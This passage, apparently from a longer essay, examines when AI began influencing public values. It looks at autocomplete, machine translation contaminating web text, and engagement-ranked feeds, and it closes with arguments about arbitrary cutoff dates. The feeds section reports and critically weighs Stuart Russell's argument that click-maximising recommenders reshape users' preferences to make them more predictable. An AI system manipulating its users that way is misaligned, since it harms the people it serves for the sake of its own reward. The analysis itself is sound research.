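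The experiments are more relevant to recent writing tools. Agarwal and colleagues note that Chrome and Edge offered autocomplete by default by 2024, and that such tools increasingly use large language models. People can use a browser's suggestions in a political post as easily as in an email. But if these tools have begun to change public values, they did so too late to support a date of 2018.

The 2023 experiment also slightly strengthens the case that GPT-3 could influence people, because it used a version of GPT-3 and found a shift in opinion. This adds little support for the 2020 date, whose main weakness is that few people came across GPT-3.

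### What could rescue the candidate

The most useful evidence would come from a long randomised trial of a program like the 2018 version of Smart Compose, with short suggestions and no instruction to take a side. Researchers would ask people to rank their values, switch the program on for some and off for others, and ask both groups again a year later. Google could have run such a trial when it launched these features, because it was already testing different versions on different groups of users. The results it published were about use, such as a fall of about 7.5% in clicks when Smart Reply stopped making its three suggestions different from one another.

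If a year of suggestions moved a value by a hundredth of a standard deviation, such a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Google had enough users in 2018, but few university researchers could recruit so many. A negative result from a smaller trial would rule out a large effect but not a tiny one.

Google released Smart Compose in English before adding Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese in 2019, so researchers could also compare changes in values among speakers of the five languages. But those changes would also reflect every other difference between the countries, and with so little text per user, those differences would almost certainly hide any effect of Smart Compose.

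The most plausible way the early products could have affected values is probably Smart Reply's tendency to suggest saying yes. Suppose a nurse gets an email from her manager asking whether she can work on Saturday, and her phone suggests two replies that accept and one that refuses. She taps an acceptance because it is quick. Psychologists have proposed that people partly infer their own attitudes from what they do, so after years of such replies she might come to see herself as someone who helps out, and care more about being that kind of person.

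Google's figures can't show whether this happened. Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third, where the program usually put a different kind of reply. People may have chosen the first reply because it came first, or because the program had correctly predicted what they wanted to say. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the order at random and see whether people agreed to more requests when an acceptance came first. They would then need to survey those people months later to see whether they also placed more importance on being helpful.

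## Machine translation

Free machine translation is the oldest of the five candidates. It went online in late 1997, 18 years before Smart Reply. It is also the clearest case of AI contaminating text without obviously influencing values. By 2011, programs had produced a large share of the translated text on the web in some languages, but the views in that text came from the people who wrote the originals.

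### A warning from 2011

People who build translation programs need parallel text, meaning the same documents in two languages, and they collect much of it from the web. A program can therefore be trained on another program's translations. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, warned that machine output would "contaminate the pool of naturally generated human data". They feared that new systems would reinforce the errors of earlier ones, which is close to what people now call model collapse.

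To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers, most of them at Google, mined the web for pages that matched an English page and searched each page's source code for plug-ins that translate a site automatically and publish the result. Of the text they found, the share produced by plug-ins was highest for Tagalog (50.6%), Hindi (44.5%) and Galician (41.9%).

The percentages cover only text that has an English counterpart, so a Hindi newspaper without an English edition would not be counted. If, hypothetically, a tenth of Tagalog text had an English counterpart, the plug-ins would account for about 5% of all Tagalog text online. However, the method misses machine translation that someone pasted into a page, because there is no plug-in to detect.

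The researchers proposed marking Google's own translations so that the company could later remove them from its training data. A translation program usually finds several versions of a sentence that are almost equally good, such as "the meeting starts at nine" and "the meeting begins at nine". A secret hash function turns each version into a string of 1s and 0s that looks random, and the program favours versions with more 1s. Ordinary text produces about as many 1s as 0s. To test a page, Google would apply the same function and check for too many 1s. Chance alone would produce 560 or more 1s in a string of 1,000 digits less than once in 10,000 tries.

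In tests on French, this method recognised 85% of the marked text, with a loss of quality that the researchers considered acceptable. When they applied the function to short runs of words, so that the mark would survive small edits, it recognised 77%. But it could not recognise other companies' translations, or anything released before Google began marking its own.

### Counting translations before GPT-3

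*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest count of translated web text. It covers 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from pages that Common Crawl, a free web archive, collected between December 2017 and February 2020. The last of these pages entered the archive about four months before OpenAI first gave outsiders access to GPT-3.

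The researchers started from an existing collection of sentence pairs and joined pairs that shared a sentence. If "hello" matched "hola" in one pair and "olá" in another, the three went into one group. This produced 2.2 billion groups, each containing one sentence in two or more languages.

Thompson and colleagues used the number of languages a sentence appeared in as a sign of machine translation, because a program can translate a page into eight languages for almost nothing, while paying people to do it is expensive. If programs produced most of the widely translated text, its quality should be lower. They tested this with a model that scores translations, using eight language pairs such as English to German. The average score fell from 74.5 for sentences in only two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. Scores fell in all eight pairs, and differences in sentence length did not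 explain the drop.

A text that appears in many languages isn't always machine translated, since people have translated the Bible into a great many. The collection may also overrepresent machine translation, because the software that matched the sentences scores machine translations higher than human ones, and Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, which often lead to translations of the same page.

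Of the sentences in the collection, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages. The collection includes only sentences that have a translation, so this is not a share of the whole web. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation, and the researchers could not calculate this share for the 36 smallest languages. Translated sentences in the ten smallest languages belonged to groups of 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translated text in smaller languages and a large fraction of all web text in those languages.

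Even a small amount of translation can produce a large share of the web pages in a small language. According to Mint's *Can AI Translate Languages the Internet Has Barely Learned?*, English accounts for about 40.6% of the pages in a 2026 release of Common Crawl, while Assamese, a language of north-east India, accounts for 0.0046%. Translating one English page in 8,800 into Assamese would double the number of Assamese pages.

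English web text also contained machine translation. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined a widely used collection of English text from April 2019. Google Patents, which translates foreign patents by machine, contributed more text than any other site. More than 10% of its patents in the collection came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because some applicants supply their own English version. These translations are unlikely to distort a picture of public values, though, because patents describe technical inventions.

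### Advice articles in eight languages

The topics of the widely translated text are more worrying for a snapshot. Thompson and colleagues had professional linguists sort 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of sentences that existed in two languages, but 40.1% of those in eight or more. Religion's share also rose, from 3.4% to 5.4%, while the shares of news and law fell.

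The researchers then looked up 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences. Most came from articles that took little effort or knowledge to write, on topics such as being taken more seriously at work or deciding to be happy. The researchers suspect that website owners published these articles in English for advertising money, then translated them by machine to earn more. A hundred sentences is a small sample, and the researchers don't claim the explanation holds for other topics or languages.

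A researcher studying values through text would look for advice about how to live. Suppose she collects opinion pieces in a small language from 2019 and finds that most of them treat happiness as a personal choice. She might conclude that speakers of the language are individualists, when she has in fact measured the outlook of a few English-language website owners.

### Small Wikipedias and newer web text

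Wikipedia matters more in small languages because they have so little other text online. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection of web text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, checked the origin of 889 Wikipedia articles in 20 languages. He flagged an article if its creator was a bot or used Wikipedia's translation tool, or if bots had done most of its recent editing. In Swahili he flagged 44 of 106 articles, or 41.5%. The share was 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese, and 7% or less in most European languages. The articles covered a fixed list of concepts, so the percentages may not hold for whole editions. The check also misses translations pasted in by hand. People are supposed to correct the translation tool's drafts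 before publishing them, so the flagged articles may not be raw machine translations.

Other estimates are higher but rougher. Volunteers in four African languages told *MIT Technology Review* that 40% to 60% of the articles in their Wikipedia editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's article, which Pam (2025) reposted in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, also describes how a new manager of the Greenlandic edition began, in about 2021, by deleting almost everything in it.

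Correcting machine translations requires enough people. In Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), the founder of a group that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles reports that its translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original. Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the Gujarati edition had only 84 active editors for about 30,800 articles in May 2026. A single bot created almost all of the six million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

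Machine translation isn't the main problem in every small language. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, inspected collections of text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. In one, 93% of the sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and public transport stations. Others were largely text in the wrong language.

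The Slovak web has a different history. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used an AI agent to search 26.5 million Slovak documents from 2013 to 2024 for defects. The largest defect was a network of machine-generated pages that made up 5.32% of the documents. The network was almost absent before 2022, grew sharply from late 2022, and accounted for 38.7% of one crawl in the first half of 2023. That timing fits the release of ChatGPT much better than the arrival of online translation.

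The agent also reported a smaller group of pages as machine-translated. A native speaker who read 14 of them, without knowing why they had been chosen, found only one to be junk or not properly Slovak. Either the agent was wrong or the translations were good enough to read as proper Slovak. Software can't reliably tell which, since *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject or one translation program often fail on others, particularly in languages with little text online.

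### Whose views does a translation carry?

A program that translates an article faithfully only conveys the author's views, as a human translator would. Some evidence suggests that programs usually do preserve the message. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023) tested Google Translate by translating text from 16 languages into English and back. The topics and meaning stayed much the same, and measurements of positive or negative feeling became only slightly less accurate. These results are averages, so they could hide rare but important changes.

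Such changes are likely to involve gender. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". To translate a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English, a program usually has to pick one, and if it picks the pronoun that appeared most often with "doctor" in its training data, it may write "he" every time. Google's engineers could stop Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns, but a translation program can't leave the pronoun out. Someone who read thousands of such sentences might find it more natural to think of doctors as men, although no author had expressed that view.

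Programs can alter wording in other ways. At a workshop with the Seediq, an Indigenous people of Taiwan, organisers asked the chatbot Grok to translate a paragraph of Chinese into Seediq. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026) reports that community members could understand the result, but that it mixed features of different Seediq dialects. Machine translation also leaves a trace of the original language. In *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021), researchers could usually identify the source language from the English translation alone if they had enough text. Neither result shows an effect on what readers value.

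The better argument for influence is that cheap translation determines which views reach readers in a given language. Comparing a program with a faithful human translator makes sense for a newspaper article that someone would have translated anyway, but much less sense for a page of six tips for new boat owners, which nobody would have paid a person to translate into eight languages. Without the program, the page would not exist in most of those languages, and its readers would have read something else or nothing.

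An AI system can influence public values without choosing anything, because influence here means a difference from what people would otherwise have valued. A defender of the "only carries" view can reply that website owners, not the program, chose those articles, and that cheap printing also changed what people read. This seems right about responsibility, but it does not rule out influence.

Chen's study allows a partial check on whether translation is spreading one culture's outlook, which might make Wikipedia's language editions more alike. It measured how differently the editions describe the same concepts. Religious concepts differed most, though the gap was statistically significant with only one of the three language models he used to measure it. If translated and bot-made articles had been masking further differences, removing them should have widened the gap, but it narrowed slightly,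 from 0.034 to 0.032 on his scale. The check therefore shows no sign that these articles made the editions more alike, but it covers only the opening sections of encyclopedia entries and doesn't measure any effect on readers.

None of these studies measured readers' attitudes, so they provide no direct evidence that machine translation has changed anyone's values. Researchers could test for distortion by randomly giving people human or machine translations of the same articles, then asking them to rank their values some months later. It would be harder to test whether values are affected by which articles become available in a language. Researchers could survey speakers before and after their language first gets a translation service, and compare them with speakers of similar languages that still have none. But a community that gets translation may also get faster internet and cheaper phones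 in the same years, which would make the effect of translation hard to isolate.

Machine translation counts as AI in the wide sense by 2011 at the latest, because the programs Venugopal and colleagues describe learned from data. How many people it reached is less clear, because the studies counted pages and sentences rather than readers. There is also no evidence on attitudes, so the case for dating the onset to late 1997 rests only on machine translation being available.

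Designers who want the snapshot only for aligning a chatbot could once have treated machine translation as an outside influence. This is harder now that people translate with chatbots, because the chatbot that changes the wording of what people read may be the one the designers want to align with those people's values.

### Different languages, different dates

Text contamination did not begin everywhere at once, and the gaps between languages are longer than the 29 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

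| Language | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog, Hindi, Galician | 2011 or earlier | Plug-ins produced over 40% of the text that researchers matched with English pages (Venugopal and colleagues) |
| English | April 2019 or earlier | Machine-translated patents in a major text collection (Dodge and colleagues) |
| Slovak | Late 2022 | Sharp growth of one network of machine-generated pages (Šuppa and colleagues) |
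| More than 70 smaller languages | 2023 or later | First machine translation service, from the Wikimedia Foundation (Diff) |

Contamination had already begun by the dates in the first two rows. The Slovak date marks a sudden increase, and some translated pages probably existed earlier. Machine translation could have begun to affect text in the last row's languages in 2023 at the earliest, although bots may have been writing in some of them before that.

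A text archive that ends in November 2022 could therefore be mostly human in English and substantially machine-made in Tagalog. Moving the cutoff back to GPT-3's release in June 2020 would not solve this, because the crawls that Thompson and colleagues studied had ended by then. Even 2010 may be too late for Hindi, but a 2010 cutoff would discard more than a decade of text in languages that no translation program could handle until 2023. Whether to set a separate cutoff for each group is a policy question, but no single date gives equally clean text in every language, a problem that surveys avoid.

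The dates of text contamination do not show whose values AI influenced first. Many Galician speakers do much of their reading in Spanish, so they may seldom see the machine-translated pages in their own language. There were far fewer such pages in English, but from late 1997 English speakers could use a translation program to read foreign websites, which would leave no trace in any archive.

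## Feeds ranked for engagement

Ranked feeds are the strongest alternative to ChatGPT as the start of AI influence on public values, even though they add no machine-written text to the web. Billions of people used them in the 2010s, and companies trained the ranking programs to affect what users did next. Some experiments have found that ranking can shift political opinions, though the largest found no change.

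### The case for "first contact"

The best-known version of the claim comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari and from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group. In their 2023 *New York Times* essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, they write, "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost." They call large language models the second contact.

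Feeds do well on the first two conditions for an onset. Many are AI in the wide sense because, as WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* explains, platforms largely choose what to show by predicting what each person will click, like, share or buy. As for reach, Facebook passed a billion monthly users in 2012, and *Feed (Facebook)*, an encyclopedia article, now puts the number at over two billion.

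People also used these feeds heavily. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2020 experiment in which participants with an ordinary Facebook feed viewed an average of 267 items a day, or about 97,000 a year. That is far more contact with AI than Smart Compose gave most Gmail users. Participants used Facebook more than most people do, and only 6.9% of what the median American user saw there was political, but at the participants' rate that is still about 18 political items a day.

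The evidence is weakest for condition (c), that contact changes people's values. Harari and colleagues say that feeds increased polarisation, undermined mental health and "unraveled democracy". In support, they link to two newspaper reports about Facebook's internal documents and to a poll on whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election fairly. A belief about who won an election is not a value, and a poll cannot show that feeds caused that belief.

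### How maximising clicks could change people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a system that maximises clicks does better by changing people's preferences than by showing them what they already like. He says the changes make people more predictable, so the system can show them things they are likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Murray quotes the passage, from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in *Algorithms That Change Us*.

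In a hypothetical example, Irene has mixed political views, and a feed can show her either balanced articles or angry, one-sided ones.

1. Irene clicks on 50% of the balanced articles. The system can't do better, because it can't tell which ones will interest her on a given day.
2. At first she clicks on only 40% of the one-sided articles, because some of them annoy her.
3. After 20 one-sided articles her views have hardened. She now clicks on 80% of the articles that take her side.

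Out of 100 articles, Irene clicks on 50 in the balanced feed. In the one-sided feed, she clicks on 8 of the first 20 (20 × 0.4), while the feed is changing her, and 64 of the remaining 80 (80 × 0.8), for a total of 72. The system can arrive at the one-sided feed by trial and error, without a theory of Irene's mind, if it tries different sequences on millions of people and repeats whatever led to more clicks. Computing's *Social media* quotes Russell's BBC Reith Lectures, in which he says the algorithm learns to modify "the user's mind" to maximise its own reward.

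The result depends on how far ahead the system looks. One-sided articles overtake balanced ones only at the 27th article. A system that chooses each article to get the next click would always pick the balanced one, which has a 50% chance of a click rather than 40%, and would never change Irene. So Russell's argument applies to systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period, like the one that converted Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, and much less to systems that only predict the next click.

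A system that optimizes for the next click can still push people in one direction if they already like one-sided articles. They click on these articles and the system shows them more, which may harden their views. This change is a side effect, since the system isn't rewarded for making people more predictable.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls Russell's claim "pretty bold and surprising" and asks what supports it. The experiments below offer little direct support. When Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources by a third, their time on Facebook did not change significantly. If one-sided feeds were much better at holding attention, that time should probably have fallen. But the study lasted three months, and Russell's argument is about effects on people over longer periods.

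### No single starting day

The main changes on five large platforms stretch from 2006 to 2018.

| Date | Platform | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Facebook | Introduces News Feed, which gathers friends' activity on one page |
| 2012 | YouTube | Starts recommending videos for the viewing time they produce, not the number of views |
| 2016 | Twitter and Instagram | Introduce ranked feeds in place of date order |
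| 2017–2018 | TikTok | Launches outside China, then absorbs the app Musical.ly; its main feed consists of recommendations, mostly from strangers |
| 2018 | Facebook | Gives more weight to posts likely to start conversations among friends and family |

The table includes only changes that users or journalists could see at the time. For an onset of AI influence, the more important change is from a ranking rule that people wrote to a model that learned from data, and Facebook's users could not see it happen. In 2010 Facebook's engineers described a formula, known as EdgeRank, that scored a post by multiplying three numbers for each interaction with it and adding up the results:

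score = sum of (closeness × type of interaction × freshness)

Facebook's early formula counted a fresh comment from a close friend for more than an old "like" from an acquaintance. Its weights were set by hand, so it was close to the fixed rules that the legal definitions exclude, even though it gave each user a different feed. By 2013 Facebook was describing a machine-learning system that weighed about 100,000 factors, which is clearly AI in the wide sense. The best estimate is therefore that AI ranking on Facebook began between 2010 and 2013, but the hand-written formula might have influenced people just as much.

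Learned models did not remove human choices either. A feed can predict the chance that someone will like a post and the chance that they will comment on it, but engineers still decide how much a comment is worth. Take a holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and a political complaint with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. If a comment counts the same as a like, the photo wins by 0.21 to 0.09. If a comment counts as 15 likes, the complaint wins by 0.65 to 0.35. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, and one decision about weights has reversed the order. (These numbers are invented, but Facebook's 2018 change was of this kind.)

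Facebook later moved in the other direction on politics. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) describes a 2021 update that explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news. Because the feed and its effects differed between 2012, 2018 and 2021, evidence from one year may not hold for another.

### Turning the ranking off

The largest experiments took place around the American presidential election of November 2020, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others with the ranked feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential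 Election* (2023).

When their feeds were in date order, people spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by over two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. But after three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their positions on issues, their hostility towards the other party, their political knowledge or other key attitudes.

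Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment alongside this one, from 24 September to 23 December, with 23,377 Facebook users. They kept the ranking but pushed down posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics, which cut the share of such posts in the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

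These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook's feed ranking was moving people's politics quickly in late 2020. They are weaker evidence about feeds in general, because ranked feeds still affected the participants who were given date order. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists as one possible explanation for the null result that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which affected the posts available to share. It also reports that people given date order spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them replaced one ranked feed with another.

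The ranked feed was also unusual during those months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during that period. The experiment may therefore have compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than it did before or afterwards. Their criticism mainly concerns exposure to misinformation, and they did not show that ordinary ranking would have changed anyone's attitudes.

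### Turning the ranking on

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a ranked feed and one in date order, so researchers could test the effects of switching from either feed to the other without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

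For people who already had the ranked feed, switching to date order did not significantly change their political attitudes, as in the Meta study. But people who switched from date order to ranking moved in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on date order, they were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25% against 20%) and to view Ukraine's president negatively (41% against 33%). They also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration, crime and inflation. A combined index of all the policy and current-events questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

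Gauthier and colleagues found that the asymmetry probably arose because people changed which accounts they followed. Ranking showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some began following those activists. Posts from followed accounts still appear in a date-order feed, so turning ranking off does not undo the change. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to ranking would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in a date-order feed than people who had never switched.

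Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen date order, and so had opted out of the default, were unusual in ways that also affected how they responded. The researchers found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for something like a desire for control.

Opinions moved in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, and neither party loyalty nor hostility between parties changed. This doesn't look much like Russell's mechanism, which should make people on both sides more extreme. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological feed, which explains the effect better.

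A second experiment on X changed the order of posts within the ranked feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes the experiment, which recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

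Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended about 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to three years or more of the long-term change in American attitudes. That comparison conveys their size but could mislead, because the national change has persisted and nobody checked whether these shifts lasted even a month. The margins of error were also wide, putting the warming effect anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

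This experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's own ranking made users more hostile, and Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect when they tested that ranking. Hostile posts also attracted no more engagement than other political posts, so a feed that maximises engagement would not necessarily favour them.

Neither experiment can establish that the influence began in the 2010s. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found it already favoured right-wing posts then. But that study examined posts rather than readers' opinions, and by 2023 the platform had a new owner and a different algorithm.

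X's reach was also limited. Nyhan and colleagues put Twitter's users at 23% of the American public. If ranking had moved all of them by 0.12 standard deviations, the national average would have moved by only about 0.03, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. Facebook reached far more people, but the experiments there found no effect.

The outcomes were also opinions about current events, except for the ranking of policy issues, which comes closer to values. Even that ranking may respond more to news than to deeper values, as people's choices of national goals do. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary by the researchers' university, the University of St.Gallen, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

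### From three months to ten years

All of the null results are compatible with an onset in the 2010s. Participants in 2020 had mostly used ranked feeds for years, so any lasting effect would already have been present in both groups when the experiment began. Removing the ranking for three months tests whether the effect wears off quickly, not whether it ever occurred. The result on X supports this explanation, because the ranking changed opinions there and removing it did not.

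Small effects could also add up. Suppose a ranked feed moves some attitude by 0.01 standard deviations every three months. Nyhan and colleagues could not have detected that, since their most precise measure could only detect effects of about 0.02 or more. If these effects didn't fade, they would total 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 standard deviations after ten years, a large change for a whole population.

But if half of the accumulated effect fades every three months, the total never gets above 0.02, because at that level fading removes the 0.01 that the feed adds each quarter. A three-month experiment would give the same result in both cases. Some fading is likely, as with the chatbot conversations, but the effect of feeds may fade less, since people see them daily and keep following the accounts they found there.

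The null results are therefore compatible with a large effect built up over a decade, but they are not evidence for one, because we would see the same results if ranking had never changed anyone's values. A supporter of the 2010s date needs positive evidence of such an effect. Nyhan and colleagues looked for one possible sign of it, but their intervention did not affect long-time Facebook users differently from other users. They acknowledge that their design cannot capture effects that accumulate over years, and they call for longer experiments and studies of new users.

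Longer experiments would still miss some of the influence if researchers assigned feeds person by person. A participant with a chronological feed lives among people with ranked feeds, talks to them and votes for politicians who write for them. Some of the influence would therefore reach both groups, as it did in Nestor's country.

The staggered dates partly address this problem. An annual survey of the same people's values, begun around 2010, could show whether the trend among Twitter users shifted after 2016, compared with similar people who used only platforms that already had ranking. But American politics also changed sharply in 2016, and Twitter users follow politics more closely than most people.

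### Does it matter that people wrote the posts?

Those who prefer a later date can reply that feeds only passed on what people had written, so any influence was human. Harari and colleagues accept the premise, writing that social media used AI "not to create content but to curate user-generated content".

The distinction matters because a feed can only show people arguments that someone has posted, and it can't answer their objections, as a chatbot can.

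But a program that only ranks posts can still influence the people who read them. In the experiment on X, people wrote the posts in both feeds, and both groups could follow the same accounts. The groups differed only in whether a program chose and ordered what they saw. By the counterfactual test, the conservative shift was therefore an effect of the ranking.

Ranking can also change what people write. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. It attributes such problems to both human behaviour and platform design, which seems right, since the politicians chose their words and their audiences rewarded them. Still, if a senator writes angrily because her calm posts reach nobody, the feed has affected the post before anyone reads it, whereas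 a faithful translator has no such effect on what an author writes.

Curation differs from generation in how it works and probably in how strongly it can persuade one person, but both can influence public values. Someone who wants a snapshot only for aligning a chatbot can still treat feeds as an outside influence. For aligning a feed, the cautious cutoff is before 2010, when Facebook still ranked posts with a one-line formula.

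## Whether every cutoff is arbitrary

Every proposed cutoff is arbitrary in some sense, because AI influence built up gradually and nobody can show that one day is better than the next. Some dates are still better than others. A 1950 cutoff would limit the evidence to a public that has mostly died, and a 2026 cutoff would include years of evidence from people who use chatbots.

### Four complaints about a date

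Suppose a company announces that it will align its chatbot with public values as they stood on 30 November 2022. Critics who call that date arbitrary could be making any of four complaints.

| Complaint | Everyday comparison | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The change was gradual, so no exact day exists | Night falls, but not at any particular second | Showing that some times are clearly before the change and others clearly after it |
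| A line is necessary, but it could lie elsewhere | A voting age of 18 | Reasons for the general area, and a check on whether nearby dates give a different result |
| The date is only a convention | Driving on the left | Showing that people gain from all using the same date |
| Someone picked the date to suit themselves | A fund manager who advertises her returns since her worst year | Fixing the date before seeing any results, or publishing results for other dates too |

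Someone can accept one of these complaints and reject the others. Nobody becomes mature on their eighteenth birthday, and a voting age of 17 would be about as easy to defend, but a country that chose 18 wasn't necessarily careless or corrupt. A voting age of 6 would be a mistake, even though it is just as exact.

The most serious charge is that a company chose its cutoff date out of self-interest, because this can make the result misleading. Suppose the company scores its chatbot against snapshots for all five candidate dates and reports only the highest score. If the chatbot fits all five equally well, and each score has an independent random error, typically 2 percentage points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The company can avoid this by announcing the date before it runs any tests, or by publishing all five scores.

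A cutoff date can also benefit a company that has run no tests. A firm that operated ranked feeds throughout the 2010s has an interest in a 2022 cutoff, because anything its feeds did to people's values before then would count as part of what the public already wanted. That is a reason to want arguments for 2022 from people with nothing to gain, though it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

### If one day is contaminated, so is the day before

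The complaint about gradual change can grow into an argument that no cutoff is possible at all:

1. Evidence about public values from 1 January 2026 is contaminated with AI influence.
2. A single day can't make the difference between clean and contaminated evidence, so if the evidence from any day is contaminated, so is the evidence from the day before.
3. Therefore, evidence from 1 January 1950 is contaminated.

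Getting from 2026 back to 1950 takes 27,759 applications of step 2, each of which seems harmless. But the same reasoning also works forward: if evidence from 1950 is clean and one day can't make the difference, then evidence from 2026 is clean too. Since the argument leads to opposite conclusions depending on where it starts, something must be wrong with it.

Philosophers know this as the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the first version is usually credited to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The argument is that one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either. Most philosophers who study vague words think the argument has a flaw, but they disagree about where.

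Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary that nobody can find. On their view, there was a first day on which the evidence was contaminated, and step 2 is false for that day. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, adds that our knowledge of such boundaries is inexact, so we can know that a case falls on one side only if slightly different cases fall there too. A designer who agrees should put the cutoff well inside the period that is clearly free of influence.

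Supervaluationists deny that "contaminated" has a hidden boundary, because nobody ever gave the word a precise meaning. They count a statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise. "Contaminated" might mean that AI has moved the national average on some value by 0.01 standard deviations, or by 0.05. Evidence from 1950 is clean on any such reading, while evidence from 2019 could be clean on some and not on others. Critics object to an odd result of the theory. It is true that a first contaminated day exists, because every reading has one, but it is not true of any particular day that it was the first.

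Others say that truth comes in degrees. Suppose contamination rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 5,000 days. In one standard system of this kind, each application of step 2 is then 0.9998 true, which is why it looks harmless, but the shortfalls add up to a complete falsehood over 5,000 steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the obvious objection that someone has to justify the particular numbers.

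Contextualists think the boundary changes with the situation. In Delia Graff Fara's version, which is also a form of epistemicism, it depends on the speaker's interests, including how much effort it takes to tell two similar cases apart. On this view, the same survey could count as clean for one purpose and contaminated for another, as steel did after the nuclear tests.

Some evidence is clearly early enough and some is clearly too late, even if the boundary between them is vague. Counting evidence as contaminated once AI has influenced even one person to any degree would make the boundary sharp. But that boundary might fall as early as 1997, if a poor machine translation of a web page changed one reader's mind that year, even though the change had no effect on any survey.

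Vagueness explains less of the disagreement about dates than it seems to. The 25-year gap between the earliest and latest candidates comes mainly from different definitions of AI and scarce evidence about attitudes. If researchers agreed on a definition and had good annual surveys, they might still disagree by a few years, but probably not by 25.

### Why people settle on 30 November 2022

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if neither could contact the other. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Neither answer is inherently better than the alternatives. Each is a focal point, an option people settle on without negotiation because it stands out.

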